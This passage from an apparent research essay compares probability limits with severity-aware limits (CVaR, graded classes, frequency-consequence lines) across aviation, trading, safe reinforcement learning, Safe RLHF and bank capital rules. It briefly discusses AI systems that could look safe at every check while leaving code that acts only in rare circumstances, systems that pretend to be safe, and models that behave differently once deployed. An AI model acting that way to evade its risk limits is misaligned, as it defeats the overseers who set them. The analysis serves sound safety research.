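With C at 1 per cent a year, each band contributes about 0.023 expected deaths, whether it runs from 1 to 10 deaths or from 100 million to a billion. The total up to 8 billion deaths is 0.24 a year, compared with more than 80,000 under the steps. The same line would allow an expected harm of 0.009 from A and about 0.01 each from B and C.

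With a slope of one, a single accident that kills a thousand people counts as no worse than a thousand accidents that kill one person each. People who consider the single accident worse can choose a steeper line. Dutch guidelines for hazardous plants have used a slope of two, so the permitted frequency falls a hundredfold when the number of deaths rises tenfold. Each band then allows a tenth as much expected harm as the one below it, and the total stays finite even if severity has no maximum.

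Aviation also has rules that don't depend on probabilities. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The FAA also exempts some cabin safety equipment from the probability limits, because evacuations vary too much for anyone to determine the odds of each scenario. Instead, it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations for that equipment.

### Severity in current AI rules

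AI rules mention severity but mostly don't attach probabilities to it. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) quotes the proposal for the European Union's AI Act, under which a system's high-risk status would depend partly on how severe and how probable the possible harm is. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) calls for developers to estimate both for each systemic risk, but the risk tiers it calls for them to define are based mainly on a model's capabilities.

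Other documents define a threshold for serious harm. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars in damage, in one incident.

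These thresholds resemble the minimum severity for aviation's catastrophic class. Above them, a disaster that kills 10,000 people counts the same as one that kills 8 billion, and none of the three documents sets a numerical probability limit for either.

### Traders whom the limits don't restrain

Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, prove that in many standard market models a CVaR limit has no effect on a trader who cares little about extreme losses, even though the case for CVaR over VaR is that it counts the size of those losses.

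Such a trader has what psychologists call an S-shaped utility function. Each extra pound of gain or loss matters less to the trader than the one before, so a loss four times as large might hurt only twice as much. Armstrong and Brigo point out that this can be rational. A trader who ruins a bank loses a job and perhaps a reputation, however large the bank's loss.

Consider a bet that wins 100, except in one scenario with a probability of 1 in 10,000, where it loses 9,900. The worst 1 per cent of outcomes contains that scenario and a 0.99 per cent chance of winning 100. The average loss over the worst 1 per cent is therefore

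$$\frac{0.0001 \times 9{,}900 - 0.0099 \times 100}{0.01} = 0.$$

The bet has no risk by this measure, because the wins inside the worst 1 per cent cancel the loss. It also costs nothing to enter if the market prices the losing scenario as though its probability were 1 per cent, which means a state price of 100. If the trader makes the bet a million times larger, it still costs nothing and its measured risk is still zero, but it wins 100 million almost every time and loses 9.9 billion once in 10,000 times.

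Armstrong and Brigo (2020), in *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*, call such a bet a ρ-arbitrage, where ρ is the risk measure the limit uses. The bet costs nothing or less, its measured risk is zero or less, and it has some chance of a gain. An ordinary arbitrage must also have no chance of a loss. The worst kind of trader wants the highest expected gain and is indifferent to losses of any size. Armstrong and Brigo prove that a limit fails to restrain this trader exactly when the market contains a ρ-arbitrage.

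The proof relies on a property called positive homogeneity, which means that doubling a position doubles its measured risk. If a bet has zero measured risk, any multiple of it also has zero measured risk, so the bet passes at any size. Positive homogeneity appeals to regulators because it seems to treat large and small firms alike. The theorem also assumes that traders can buy unlimited quantities at a fixed price.

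The 2017 theorem covers markets where state prices have no upper limit. The trader makes the losing scenario rarer and the loss larger, keeping the expected loss about the same. With the square-root preferences described above, each hundredfold cut in the probability makes the loss a hundred times larger but only ten times as painful, so it lowers the trader's expected utility by only a tenth as much. The trader also receives more and more for taking on the loss, because the rarest scenarios have the highest state prices. The trader can get as close as they like to the highest possible utility, just as they could without the risk limit.

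A limit on VaR is weaker than one on CVaR at the same level, so it fails too. *The Interplay between Utility and Risk in Portfolio Selection* (2025) describes a simpler case, a bond that pays more than a safe one unless the issuer defaults. Investors can borrow to buy more and more of it, increasing their expected wealth without bound while staying within the VaR limit.

How much this matters in practice depends on the market. Armstrong and Brigo show that in a complete market, a limit on the worst 1 per cent is open to ρ-arbitrage only if some scenarios have a state price of at least 100. The Black-Scholes model contains such scenarios, but if a share's excess return is half its volatility over a year, their total probability under the model's formula is only about 1 in 10²¹. If all assets have normally distributed returns and nobody trades options, ρ-arbitrage would need an excess return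 more than 2.665 times the volatility, which is unrealistic for investments of a year or less.

Armstrong and Brigo also tested actual market prices for options on the S&P 500, a US share index, from a week in February 2014, including the gap between buying and selling prices. They used two models in which large price moves are more common than under a normal distribution. On all five days, both models contained ρ-arbitrages against limits on the worst 0.4 per cent of outcomes, and therefore also against limits on the worst 1 per cent. The exact thresholds are uncertain, since two runs of the same model on the same day gave less than 0.01 per cent in one case and 0.29 per cent in the other. The test still shows that the problem can arise outside an idealized market.

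### Two ways to restrain the trader

Armstrong and Brigo's own remedy is to make larger losses count more than proportionally. If X is the trader's profit, the risk manager requires

$$E\big[\max(-X,0)^{\gamma}\big] \le K,\qquad \gamma > 1.$$

This limit is based on a concave utility function, so each extra pound lost hurts the risk manager more than the last. With γ at 2, the bet above scores 0.0001 × 9,900², or 9,801. Doubling the bet quadruples the score, so a large enough bet reaches any cap.

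Armstrong and Brigo prove that, in a market with a finite number of assets and no gap between buying and selling prices, such a limit fails only if the market contains an ordinary arbitrage. In a complete market, the limit restrains a trader with limited liability if the average of the state price raised to the power γ/(γ − 1) is finite and the trader's budget couldn't already buy nearly all the satisfaction they could want. In the Black-Scholes model, that average is finite for every γ above 1, so even a slight curve is enough.

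The exponent plays the same role as the one in Föllmer and Leukert's *Efficient Hedging*. If the regulator in the A-B-C example capped average squared severity, the optimizer would rank scenarios by g/S². C would then outrank A only if its gain exceeded 100 million, compared with 10,000 under the cap on expected harm.

Another remedy is to apply the limit continuously. In Armstrong, Brigo and Tse (2020), *The Importance of Dynamic Risk Constraints for Limited Liability Operators*, the risk manager checks the trader's position at every moment. At each check, the manager calculates the position's VaR or CVaR over a short window, such as 30 trading days, assuming that the trader's shareholding stays the same.

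They prove that this restrains the trader if the share's Sharpe ratio, its excess return divided by its volatility, is below a threshold. With a limit on the worst 1 per cent of cases, a 30-day window and an interest rate of zero, the threshold for CVaR is about 7.7. The share in their example has a ratio of 0.6. The threshold rises with a shorter window or a smaller fraction of worst cases, but doesn't depend on how large a loss the limit allows.

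The continuous limit works because it caps the number of shares the trader can hold. To copy the bet above by trading shares, the trader would sometimes need an enormous position, which the cap prevents. The size of the permitted loss still matters to the bank. In the example, a risk-averse manager would prefer no trading at all once the permitted loss exceeds about 1.3 times the initial capital.

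But the remedy fails again if the trader can buy derivatives, contracts whose payoff depends on a later price. The trader buys a contract that comfortably meets the limit despite carrying a very unlikely but enormous loss. If the market moves the position close to the limit, the trader exchanges the contract for another that comfortably meets it. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the trader can arrange to make only a finite number of these exchanges, which puts off both the losses and the breach of the limit. For such traders, they suggest stress tests on chosen scenarios or a limit based on concave utility.

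### Whether an AI resembles the trader

An AI whose reward leaves out harm has even less incentive to avoid extreme losses than a trader with S-shaped utility, who minds a larger loss slightly more than a smaller one. But the AI's position under a harm limit differs from the trader's because of what the limit measures.

Herdegen, Khan and Munari (2024), in *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses*, call a risk measure sensitive to large losses if any position that might lose money becomes unacceptable when scaled up enough. In general, neither VaR nor CVaR has this property. CVaR has it for positions that can only lose, because they have no gains to offset the losses, but VaR lacks it even for those. *ρ-arbitrage and ρ-consistent pricing for star-shaped risk measures* (2022) shows that if a measure lacks a strong form of this property, some market without ordinary arbitrage still contains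 a ρ-arbitrage.

Severity is zero when nothing goes wrong and is never negative. An AI under a CVaR cap on severity therefore can't use gains to cancel losses, as a trader can. If it doubled every harm, it would double its CVaR.

It becomes available if the severity scale subtracts benefits from harms. Suppose a medical AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 9,900 people and otherwise saves 100 lives. Its CVaR over the worst 1 per cent is zero when measured in net deaths, as it was for the bet, and would stay at zero if the AI worked on a million times the scale. The CVaR is 99 when measured in deaths caused. A regulator who wants the cap to work should therefore count harms separately from benefits.

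Even then, a CVaR cap lets an AI cause an extreme harm if the probability is small enough. A cap of 10 deaths, averaged over the worst 1 per cent of outcomes, allows a probability of about 1 in 80 billion that 8 billion people die. An indifferent optimizer would use its allowance that way only if the gain were large in proportion to the harm. A trader may find such gains, because state prices can rise without limit. An AI that saves fuel or repair costs probably can't, because those savings have a maximum and severity can keep growing. Capping an AI's reward would limit its gains in the same way.

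Limits that apply continuously work for shares by restricting what the trader holds, and a developer could likewise restrict the money, machines and permissions that an AI controls at any time. But an AI that can write contracts or leave behind code that acts only in rare circumstances would be more like the trader in derivatives, whose position looks safe at every check.

### Agreeing on a scale

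Any limit that counts severity needs a scale, and reasonable scales disagree. Beckers and colleagues measure harm as a shortfall from a default, the level of well-being that a person could expect. If an action causes an outcome of value u, when another action would have led to a better value u′, the harm is

$$\max\big(0,\ \min(d,\,u') - u\big),$$

where d is the default. If several alternatives would have been better, the largest figure counts.

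The choice of default can reverse a decision. In one of their examples, a drug keeps a patient stable, at a value of 0.5. Surgery brings a full recovery, at a value of 1, but has a small chance of killing the patient, at a value of 0. If that chance is 1 per cent and the default is full health, the drug does a harm of 0.5 and surgery an expected harm of 0.01, so surgery is less harmful. If the default is 0.5 because the patient has got used to the drug, the drug does no harm and surgery has an expected harm of 0.005, so the drug is less harmful.

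Whether a treatment meets a cap on harm can also depend on how causing harm is defined. Beckers and colleagues compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. One cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, and the other cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. With either treatment, 20 per cent of patients die. Under a rival definition, which compares each treatment only with no treatment, the first treatment harms no one and the second harms 10 per cent of patients. By their own definition, which considers all the alternatives, the first harms 16 per cent and the second 20 per cent. A cap of 5 per cent would allow the first treatment under the rival definition and forbid both under theirs.

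Adding up harms across people causes two further problems. If a headache counts as any positive amount of harm, enough headaches outweigh a death, and an optimizer under a cap on total harm would cause a death to avoid that many headaches. A sum also ignores who suffers. Beckers and colleagues observe that people would feel quite differently about a policy that harms 1,000 people at random and one that harms 1,000 people from a single poor minority. They propose adding a penalty when a policy does disproportionate harm to any group on a predefined list.

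They also consider weighting probabilities the way people seem to. In their example, driving 20 per cent slower would halve a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal crash, yet most people drive at the speed limit. That preference makes sense if they treat such a small probability as zero. This may describe drivers well, but it would be a dangerous rule for an AI, because a harm limit that rounded small probabilities down to zero would ignore rare catastrophes.

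Graded limits require less agreement than a cap on expected harm. People have to agree only roughly how bad an accident is to place it in a class, and they don't have to decide how many broken wrists equal a death. But they must defend the boundaries between classes, and an optimizer has a reason to keep a harm just below a boundary.

### Estimating very rare harms

The probabilities of severe harms are usually the hardest to estimate. To show by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that a failure has a probability below p, a developer needs about 3/p independent trials without a failure. For a probability of one in a million, that is about 3 million trials. With C at 1 per cent, the frequency-consequence line above limits the probability of 8 billion deaths to 1 in 800 billion, and testing for that limit would take about 2.4 trillion trials.

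The Alignment Research Center has proposed estimating such probabilities from a network's internal structure. Suppose a network behaves catastrophically only when 20 internal features are active together, and each is active in 1 per cent of cases. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which can be calculated without finding an input that causes one. But if the same unusual situation activates all 20, the features are not independent, and the probability could be as high as 1 per cent.

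In the centre's experiments, these methods had not yet done better than importance sampling, an older technique that tests risky inputs more often and then corrects for the oversampling. The proposal also needs a detector that recognizes catastrophic outputs, and the researchers write that they don't know how to build one. Their detector would return only yes or no, but a limit that counts severity would need one that also estimates how bad each catastrophe is.

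The centre argues that rough estimates would still be useful. A system that is only pretending to be safe will sometimes decide to cause a catastrophe, which makes catastrophes so much more likely than they would be by accident that even an inaccurate estimate could show the difference.

If a system's failures followed a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1 or less, their average severity would be infinite, and any positive probability of failure would break a cap on expected harm or CVaR. A cap on average squared severity is more demanding, because that average is infinite for any exponent of 2 or less. The curved limits that best restrain a trader therefore also require the most information about extreme harms.

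A maximum severity makes the average finite, but most of that average can come from harms of a size nobody has seen. With an exponent of 0.8, a smallest harm of one death and a maximum of 8 billion, the average is about 474 deaths. In a record of 1,000 accidents, there is about an even chance that none caused more than 10,000 deaths. An analyst who took 10,000 as the maximum would get an average of about 28. An AI that met a cap on expected harm by the analyst's estimate could therefore exceed the cap 17-fold.

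Graded limits and frequency-consequence lines avoid the infinite average because they require only the probability that harm exceeds each level, but they don't make those probabilities easier to estimate. Restricting what the AI can affect sets a maximum severity without relying on a record of past accidents, as long as the restriction holds.

### Guarantees for every individual case

A cap on expected harm still limits only an average over all situations, so it doesn't determine who bears the harm or when it occurs. A regulator might therefore want the limit to hold in each situation.

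There are mathematical obstacles to this. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2021) studies methods that learn from data without assuming anything about the data's distribution. Earlier work had proved that, when cases vary continuously, such a method can guarantee a low error rate in every individual case only by making predictions too wide to be useful, because data almost never contain two identical cases and so can't be used to estimate how often the method fails in any one of them.

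Barber and colleagues consider a weaker guarantee, that the error rate is at most ε in every group that makes up at least a share δ of cases. Lowering the overall error rate to εδ achieves this, because even if all the errors fell in one group with a share of δ, that group's error rate would be only ε. If ε is 1 per cent and groups can be as small as 1 per cent of cases, this approach requires an overall error rate of 1 in 10,000. Barber and colleagues prove that if the guarantee has to cover every possible group of that size, no method can do much better without making assumptions about the distribution.

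The usual reply is to guarantee the limit only for groups named in advance, such as particular districts, seasons or types of patient. The developer then tests and adjusts the system on each group separately. Conformal prediction, which derives guarantees from data, needs at least 99 examples from each group to guarantee an error rate of 1 per cent, and at least 9,999 to guarantee 1 in 10,000.

These examples take longer to collect for rare groups than for common ones, and the rare groups may include the most dangerous situations. If a northern city has five dangerously cold nights a year, collecting 99 of them takes about 20 years.

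## Simulations and training experiments that compare the bounds

In a simulator, experimenters can make dangerously cold nights as frequent as they want and record how severe each failure is. They could therefore run the same optimizer under a probability limit and then under a limit that accounts for severity, and compare the failures. Existing experiments either compare the limits without measuring the severity of the failures or measure severity without including a probability limit.

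### Choosing treatments and repair schedules

*Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (Kim and Jang, 2026) compares the bounds most directly. A planner has a list of strategies, such as ways of treating patients with sepsis, and a budget for the total amount of treatment. The planner doesn't know in advance how much treatment a strategy will use, because that depends on how each patient responds. The harm event is a budget overrun, severity is the size of the overrun, and ε is the tolerated probability of an overrun.

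They test four rules, each of which picks the strategy with the best outcome among those that meet its requirement. The simplest requires the average cost to be within the budget. The upper-bound rule adds to the average a safety margin proportional to the cost's standard deviation. The chance constraint requires the probability of an overrun to be at most ε, and the CVaR rule requires the average cost of the worst fraction ε of cases to be within the budget.

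The main tests simulate sepsis treatment, tumour treatment, intensive care and jet engine maintenance, with 21 to 25 strategies in each setting. Kim and Jang apply the rules to estimates with a typical error of 15 per cent, then check each choice against the true results, which they can calculate for every strategy.

In the sepsis simulator, with a budget of 12 treatments and ε at 20 per cent, the strategy chosen using the average-cost rule exceeded the budget 42.7 per cent of the time. The strategy chosen using the chance constraint exceeded it 12.6 per cent of the time, but survival was about 23 percentage points lower. Loosening ε from 2 to 50 per cent raised survival by about 44 percentage points, which suggests that a regulator with a strict limit might face pressure to relax it.

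The CVaR rule is much stricter than the chance constraint at the same ε, so comparing them at that setting would be unfair. With ε at 20 per cent in the sepsis simulator, strategies chosen under the CVaR rule overran about 2.4 per cent of the time, against 9.6 per cent under the chance constraint. Kim and Jang therefore compare outcomes at settings where the strategies chosen under each rule overrun equally often.

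| Setting | CVaR rule: difference from chance constraint | Upper-bound rule: difference from chance constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 0.21 points | 0.24 points |
| Tumour | 0.58 points | 0.76 points |
| Intensive care | 0.04 points | 0.12 points |
| Engine maintenance | 4.9 points | 5.3 points |

In the three medical settings, the rules practically tie. In engine maintenance, the CVaR and upper-bound rules both do better than the chance constraint.

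That advantage has little to do with severity, however. It comes from a single budget, three crew-hours, where the choice is in effect between two strategies. The more productive one keeps engines running about 56 percentage points more often and overruns the budget 25 per cent of the time. A chance constraint with ε at 30 per cent should have allowed it, but errors in the cost estimates made an overrun look much more likely than it was. The CVaR rule allowed this strategy at its loosest setting, where the "worst" fraction is all of the cases and the rule applies only to the average.

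The ties are also less informative than they look, because in all four settings the strategies run along a single scale from cautious to aggressive. Two strategies on such a scale that overrun equally often are probably neighbours, if not the same strategy, so each rule chooses from much the same ordered list. Selection for severity requires strategies that overrun equally often but by very different amounts. Kim and Jang also report how often the chosen strategies overran but not by how much, so we can't tell from their results whether the chance constraint led to larger overruns.

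They do give a criterion for choosing between the rules. If an overrun does about the same harm whatever its size, as when a maintenance team exceeds its crew-hours by one shift or by three, the planner should limit the frequency of overruns. If the harm grows with the size of the overrun, as with a lifetime limit on exposure to a drug, the planner should limit the average severity with CVaR. With CVaR, however, the planner must calibrate ε separately for each setting. At every ε below 100 per cent, the average probability of an overrun under the strategies chosen with CVaR was at most about a third of ε in the medical settings and a tenth of ε in engine maintenance.

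One of their results is relevant to any certificate that relies on a learned model. They trained a simple statistical model to predict costs in the intensive-care setting. Its predictions were about 5 per cent too low on average, but for individual strategies the errors ranged from 28 per cent too low to 79 per cent too high. With ε at 20 per cent, the strategies selected under the chance constraint using these predictions actually overran about 32 per cent of the time. Optimization favours strategies that appear both rewarding and safe, and some of these appeared safe only because the model had underestimated their costs. The average error did not reveal these underestimates.

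### Robots that learn by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, an AI learns a policy by trial and error. It receives a reward for doing its task and, in versions designed for safety, incurs a cost when it does harm. *Risk-constrained reinforcement learning with percentile risk criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2018) went beyond limiting the average cost. According to Kim and Jang, its method can limit either the CVaR of the total cost or the probability that the total exceeds a threshold.

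Most methods still limit the average cost. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured the cost of the worst runs. They used simulated robots from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of test tasks, with a cost limit of 25 units per run of up to 1,000 steps. A robot incurs cost at every step in which it breaks a safety rule in the navigation tasks or exceeds a speed limit in the running tasks, so severity here mainly reflects how long violations last. After training, they tested each policy on 100 runs and averaged the cost of the ten worst.

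They first tried five standard methods that limit average cost, on three navigation tasks. The worst tenth of runs cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of these policies also missed the budget on average, though, so the training had failed to enforce even the limit it was given. The clearer cases are navigation policies that met the budget on average:

| Task | Training method | Reward | Average cost | Average cost of worst 10% of runs |
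|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| Pushing a box | SAC-Lagrangian | 0 | 8 | 76 |
| Pushing a box | OQ-SAC | −0.1 | 20 | 204 |

CPO and SAC-Lagrangian limit average cost, while Tetteh and Fleming's own method, OQ-SAC, penalizes the predicted cost of the worst quarter of outcomes. In the box-pushing task, the worst tenth of runs accounted for nearly all the cost under both methods.

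A low average can therefore hide very bad runs, but these runs are poor evidence for the ranking rule because the policies in the table barely did their tasks. CPO earned a reward of 2.9 for reaching the goal, while other policies earned about 25. An optimizer that fails selectively should earn substantial reward from its failures, and these robots earned very little.

Tetteh and Fleming then tried stricter constraints on two of the navigation tasks, in 38 training runs. Some robots tracked the remaining budget, and others had penalties based on the worst recent runs or on predictions of the worst outcomes. As the penalties rose, the reward fell towards zero, but the cost of the worst tenth of runs stayed above about 130. A limit that accounts for severity doesn't help if training can't find a policy that meets it.

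OQ-SAC did much better on the running tasks. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, it had no violations in its final tests and an average reward of 2,868. SAC-Lagrangian had a higher average reward, 3,255, but the cost in its worst tenth of runs was 597. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, OQ-SAC's reward was more than twice SAC-Lagrangian's, and the cost in its worst tenth of runs was 1, compared with 97 for SAC-Lagrangian.

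A version of OQ-SAC that penalized average cost instead of the worst outcomes was also safe on both robots, so the penalty on the worst outcomes may not be what made OQ-SAC safe. Standard methods with a lower target for average cost also produced safe policies, although Tetteh and Fleming tried this in only one training run per setting.

There is a simple reason why a lower average can be enough. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) uses the inequality

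$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\varepsilon}(Z) \le \frac{E[Z]}{\varepsilon},$$

which holds for any cost Z that is never negative. If the average cost is at most 2.5, the worst tenth of runs can't cost more than 25 on average. The same inequality explains why experiments should match the strictness of the limits, as Kim and Jang do. A CVaR limit of 25 demands more than an average limit of 25, so a robot trained under it may be safer simply because it faces a stricter limit.

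Tetteh and Fleming suggest that training can control the worst runs only when a robot can often be safe and productive in the same run. In a navigation task where the robot has to press buttons, only 7 per cent of OQ-SAC's test runs were safe. In another navigation task, increasing the number of hazards from one to eight raised the cost of the worst tenth of runs from 41 to 177, while the reward hardly changed. That comparison used a single training run for each number of hazards, and a test with two hazards didn't fit the pattern.

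The main results usually rest on three training runs per method. In every running task, at least one method controlled the worst runs, but no method did so in any navigation task, so other differences between the two kinds of task could explain this result. The experiments did not include a policy trained under a fixed limit on the probability of harm.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does train under such a limit, on humanoid and flying robots. But its method is stricter than a plain chance constraint. It assigns a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1) to each unsafe step and −δ/(T + 1) to each safe one, where δ is the permitted failure probability and a run has T + 1 steps. The expected total must be zero or less. Without discounting of later costs, this means that

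$$E[\text{number of unsafe steps}] \le \delta.$$

The probability of at least one unsafe step can't exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so the chance constraint also holds. A robot that stays unsafe for ten steps whenever it fails can therefore fail in only a tenth as many runs as one that recovers after a single step. This largely fixes a weakness of the plain chance constraint, which doesn't limit further harm after the first failure. An experiment that used this method would thus tend to underestimate the harm that a plain chance constraint allows.

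The test tasks also limit what these experiments can show. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) applies a CVaR limit to a robot's speed, which varies by degree, but gives each navigation violation a value of 1 because it has no comparable measure for navigation. A gentle touch and a violent crash therefore count the same at each step. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) adds some gradation by penalizing a robot before it collides with anything. It still limits the total penalty over a run, so a long series of near misses could count as much as a collision.

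### Offsetting across prompts in language models

A language model's failures can vary more than a robot's, because a bad answer may be a rude remark or instructions for making a poison. Developers commonly train these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and a second model learns to predict their preferences. Safe RLHF, a version that Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, scores answers separately for helpfulness and harmfulness. It trains the model to maximize average helpfulness while keeping average harmfulness below a limit.

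Harmfulness scores are negative for safe answers and positive for unsafe ones, and the limit on the average score is usually zero. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* that safe answers can therefore offset unsafe ones, which they call "safety compensation". In their example, a model's answers to two prompts score −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, so the model passes even though one answer is unsafe. It would still pass if the second score doubled to +10.

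An optimizer can exploit this by making the model extra cautious on prompts where caution reduces helpfulness only slightly, which offsets harmful answers on prompts where those answers score as especially helpful. The resulting model may be too cautious with some people and dangerous with others. The medical AI that subtracted lives saved from deaths caused had the same loophole, and the remedy in both cases is to count only the harm. Peng and colleagues replace each score C with max(C, 0), which turns the scores in the example into 0 and 5, with an average of 2.5, so the model now fails.

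Rectified policy optimization is a training method in which safe answers affect only the training for helpfulness. Unsafe answers also add a penalty that pushes the model away from harm. The training therefore doesn't reward making a safe answer even safer.

Peng and colleagues tested this on a model that already met the limit on average, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training under the average limit made it no safer, while their method reduced the number of unsafe answers. They report similar results for a model that started above the limit and for one that started close to it. This is good evidence that offsetting happens in training as well as in theory. But they counted the answers that a learned scoring model rated unsafe, which doesn't show whether the remaining unsafe answers became milder or worse.

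A limit on average harmfulness lets harmless responses offset harmful ones, even if the limit must be met with high probability. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) extends Safe RLHF with the approach of Thomas and colleagues, so that training is unlikely to return a model whose average harmfulness exceeds the limit. A model with harmfulness scores of −10 and +5 would still pass.

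### Training on the worst answers

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, also start from the problem of offsetting. They build on an earlier method that samples several answers to each prompt and trains the model to improve the worst fraction α of them. They let the user choose α after training, so a single model can be very cautious about medical advice and less cautious about fiction. In their experiments on models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, the single model performed about as well as separate models trained for each α.

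The method prevents good answers from offsetting bad ones to the same prompt. But the objective averages over prompts, so good results on one prompt can still offset bad results on another. Suppose higher scores are better and one model's worst tenth of answers averages −1 on each of two prompts. A second model's worst tenth averages −10 on the first prompt and +9 on the second. Its overall average is −0.5, so training would favor it, although its worst answers to the first prompt are much worse. The comparison covers different ways of training on the worst answers, but it includes no model trained under a limit on how often answers are harmful.

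*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) constrains the whole range of harmfulness scores. For every level of harmfulness, the trained model must be no more likely to exceed that level than a reference model is:

$$P(C_{\text{new}} > c) \le P(C_{\text{ref}} > c)\quad\text{for every } c.$$

This is a severity-graded limit with a separate class for every possible score. The reference model's behaviour sets the limit, as a regulator's line would. Very safe answers can't offset very harmful ones, because each level has its own limit. The paper reports that this training made models more robust to safety violations than Safe RLHF did, with competitive helpfulness. The protection depends on the reference model, because if that model seldom gives catastrophic answers, the new one is still allowed to give them as often.

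Developers can also try to control the worst answers without relying on the training objective. Automatic toxicity scores are cheap but may disagree with human judgement, so *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses conformal methods to give statistical guarantees about tail risk, including CVaR. These guarantees assume that future cases resemble the ones used for calibration. A user who searches for prompts that bring out the most harmful answers breaks that assumption, and an AI that behaves differently once deployed might break it too.

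### A test of the central prediction

None of these experiments directly tests the central prediction that stronger optimization under a fixed ε makes the average failure more severe when gain and severity rise together. Kim and Jang come closest. In the tumour setting, they increased the number of available strategies from 50 to 10,000 while keeping the limit on the probability of an overrun fixed. The success rate of the chosen treatment rose from 86.1 to 90.0 per cent, so the larger search found better strategies. But they don't report the size of the overruns. All the strategies were also versions of one rule, which treats a patient whenever the tumour exceeds a set volume, so the added strategies mostly used thresholds between the existing ones and introduced few new kinds of failure.

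A small calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose each candidate policy fails in exactly one situation, and that situation has probability ε. Severities follow the earlier Pareto distribution, with a minimum of one death and an exponent of 1.5, and the gain from each failure is proportional to its severity. An optimizer draws n policies at random and keeps the most rewarding. For large n, the average severity of its failures is about

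$$E[S\mid H]\approx 2.68\,n^{2/3}.$$

With one candidate, the average is 3 deaths per failure. It rises to about 13 with 10 candidates, 58 with 100 and 268 with 1,000. The probability of failure is ε in all four cases, so the certificate would be identical. If gain and severity were unrelated, the average would stay at 3 however many candidates were searched.

A real test would replace this formula with a learning system, such as a robot in a simulated warehouse with many hazards that it can recognize in advance. Each hazard would have a known severity and a known saving from skipping its precaution. The experimenter would leave severity out of the reward and set a fixed limit on the probability that a run includes any harm. The experimenter would then vary how long the robot trains or how many candidate policies it chooses from.

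The test needs three versions of the warehouse. In the first, the savings rise with severity, and the ranking rule predicts that more optimization makes failures worse. In the second, the savings are unrelated to severity, and the rule predicts no consistent effect. In the third, the savings fall as severity rises, and the rule predicts milder failures. Without the second and third versions, the experimenter couldn't tell whether worse failures came from selection or from some other effect of longer training.

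The experimenter would also have to make sure the policies fail equally often. Policies with little training may exceed the limit or fail less often than it allows, and either would distort the comparison. With ε at 1 per cent, collecting 1,000 failures takes about 100,000 test runs for each policy, which is practical in a fast simulator. Comparing the average severity of these failures with that of randomly chosen ones would give the selection factor. The experimenter could then use the same warehouse to test a cap on expected harm and a CVaR cap, each adjusted so that the robot earned the same reward as under the probability limit.

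For a language model, an experiment could set a fixed limit on the share of answers that a classifier labels harmful. Independent raters would score how harmful those answers were, and training would never use their scores.

The prediction could well fail for systems that learn only by trial and error. Such a system has to encounter a situation before it can discover what it would gain by failing there, and a situation with a probability of 1 in 100,000 rarely comes up in training. The system might therefore fail in common situations for a moderate reward, even if failing in rare ones would bring a much larger reward. A system that can reason about situations it has never encountered wouldn't have this limitation, so the experiment should include both kinds of system.

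## Banks and offenders under rules that ignore the size of the harm

People can reason about situations they have never encountered, and some have worked for years under rules that resemble a fixed ε. Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, regulators measured the trading risk of large banks by value at risk (VaR), which ignores how large the rarest losses are. Some criminal laws impose the same sentence for offences of very different severity. Nobody introduced these rules as an experiment, so their effects are hard to separate from those of other events at the time.

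### How banks' capital rules worked before the crisis

A bank's capital is the money shareholders have put into the business or left in it, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Managers often want to hold little capital, because the same profit is then a higher return on equity. The Basel Committee, where bank regulators from many countries agree on common standards, therefore recommends minimum amounts.

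For trading portfolios, an amendment of 1996 let banks calculate the minimum from their own VaR models. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, set out the formula. The bank estimates the loss that its portfolio should exceed in only 1 per cent of ten-day periods, and must hold

$$\text{capital} = \max\big(\mathrm{VaR}_{\text{yesterday}},\; k \times \mathrm{VaR}_{\text{60-day average}}\big).$$

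The multiplier k is at least 3. Regulators check the model by counting exceptions, which are days when the bank loses more than the one-day VaR it reported. Up to four exceptions in a year leave k at 3. Five to nine bring closer scrutiny and raise k in steps, and ten or more raise it to 4. Each exception counts once, no matter how far the loss exceeds VaR.

Suppose one position earns 1 million in most ten-day periods but has a 0.5 per cent chance of losing 1 billion. Another also earns 1 million in most periods but has a 2 per cent chance of losing 20 million. Taken alone, the first has no VaR and needs no capital under the formula, although it loses about 4 million per period on average. The second makes money on average but has a VaR of 20 million and needs 60 million in capital.

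The formula lets a bank have as high a VaR as it wants, provided it holds enough capital. But UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, also capped its traders' VaR.

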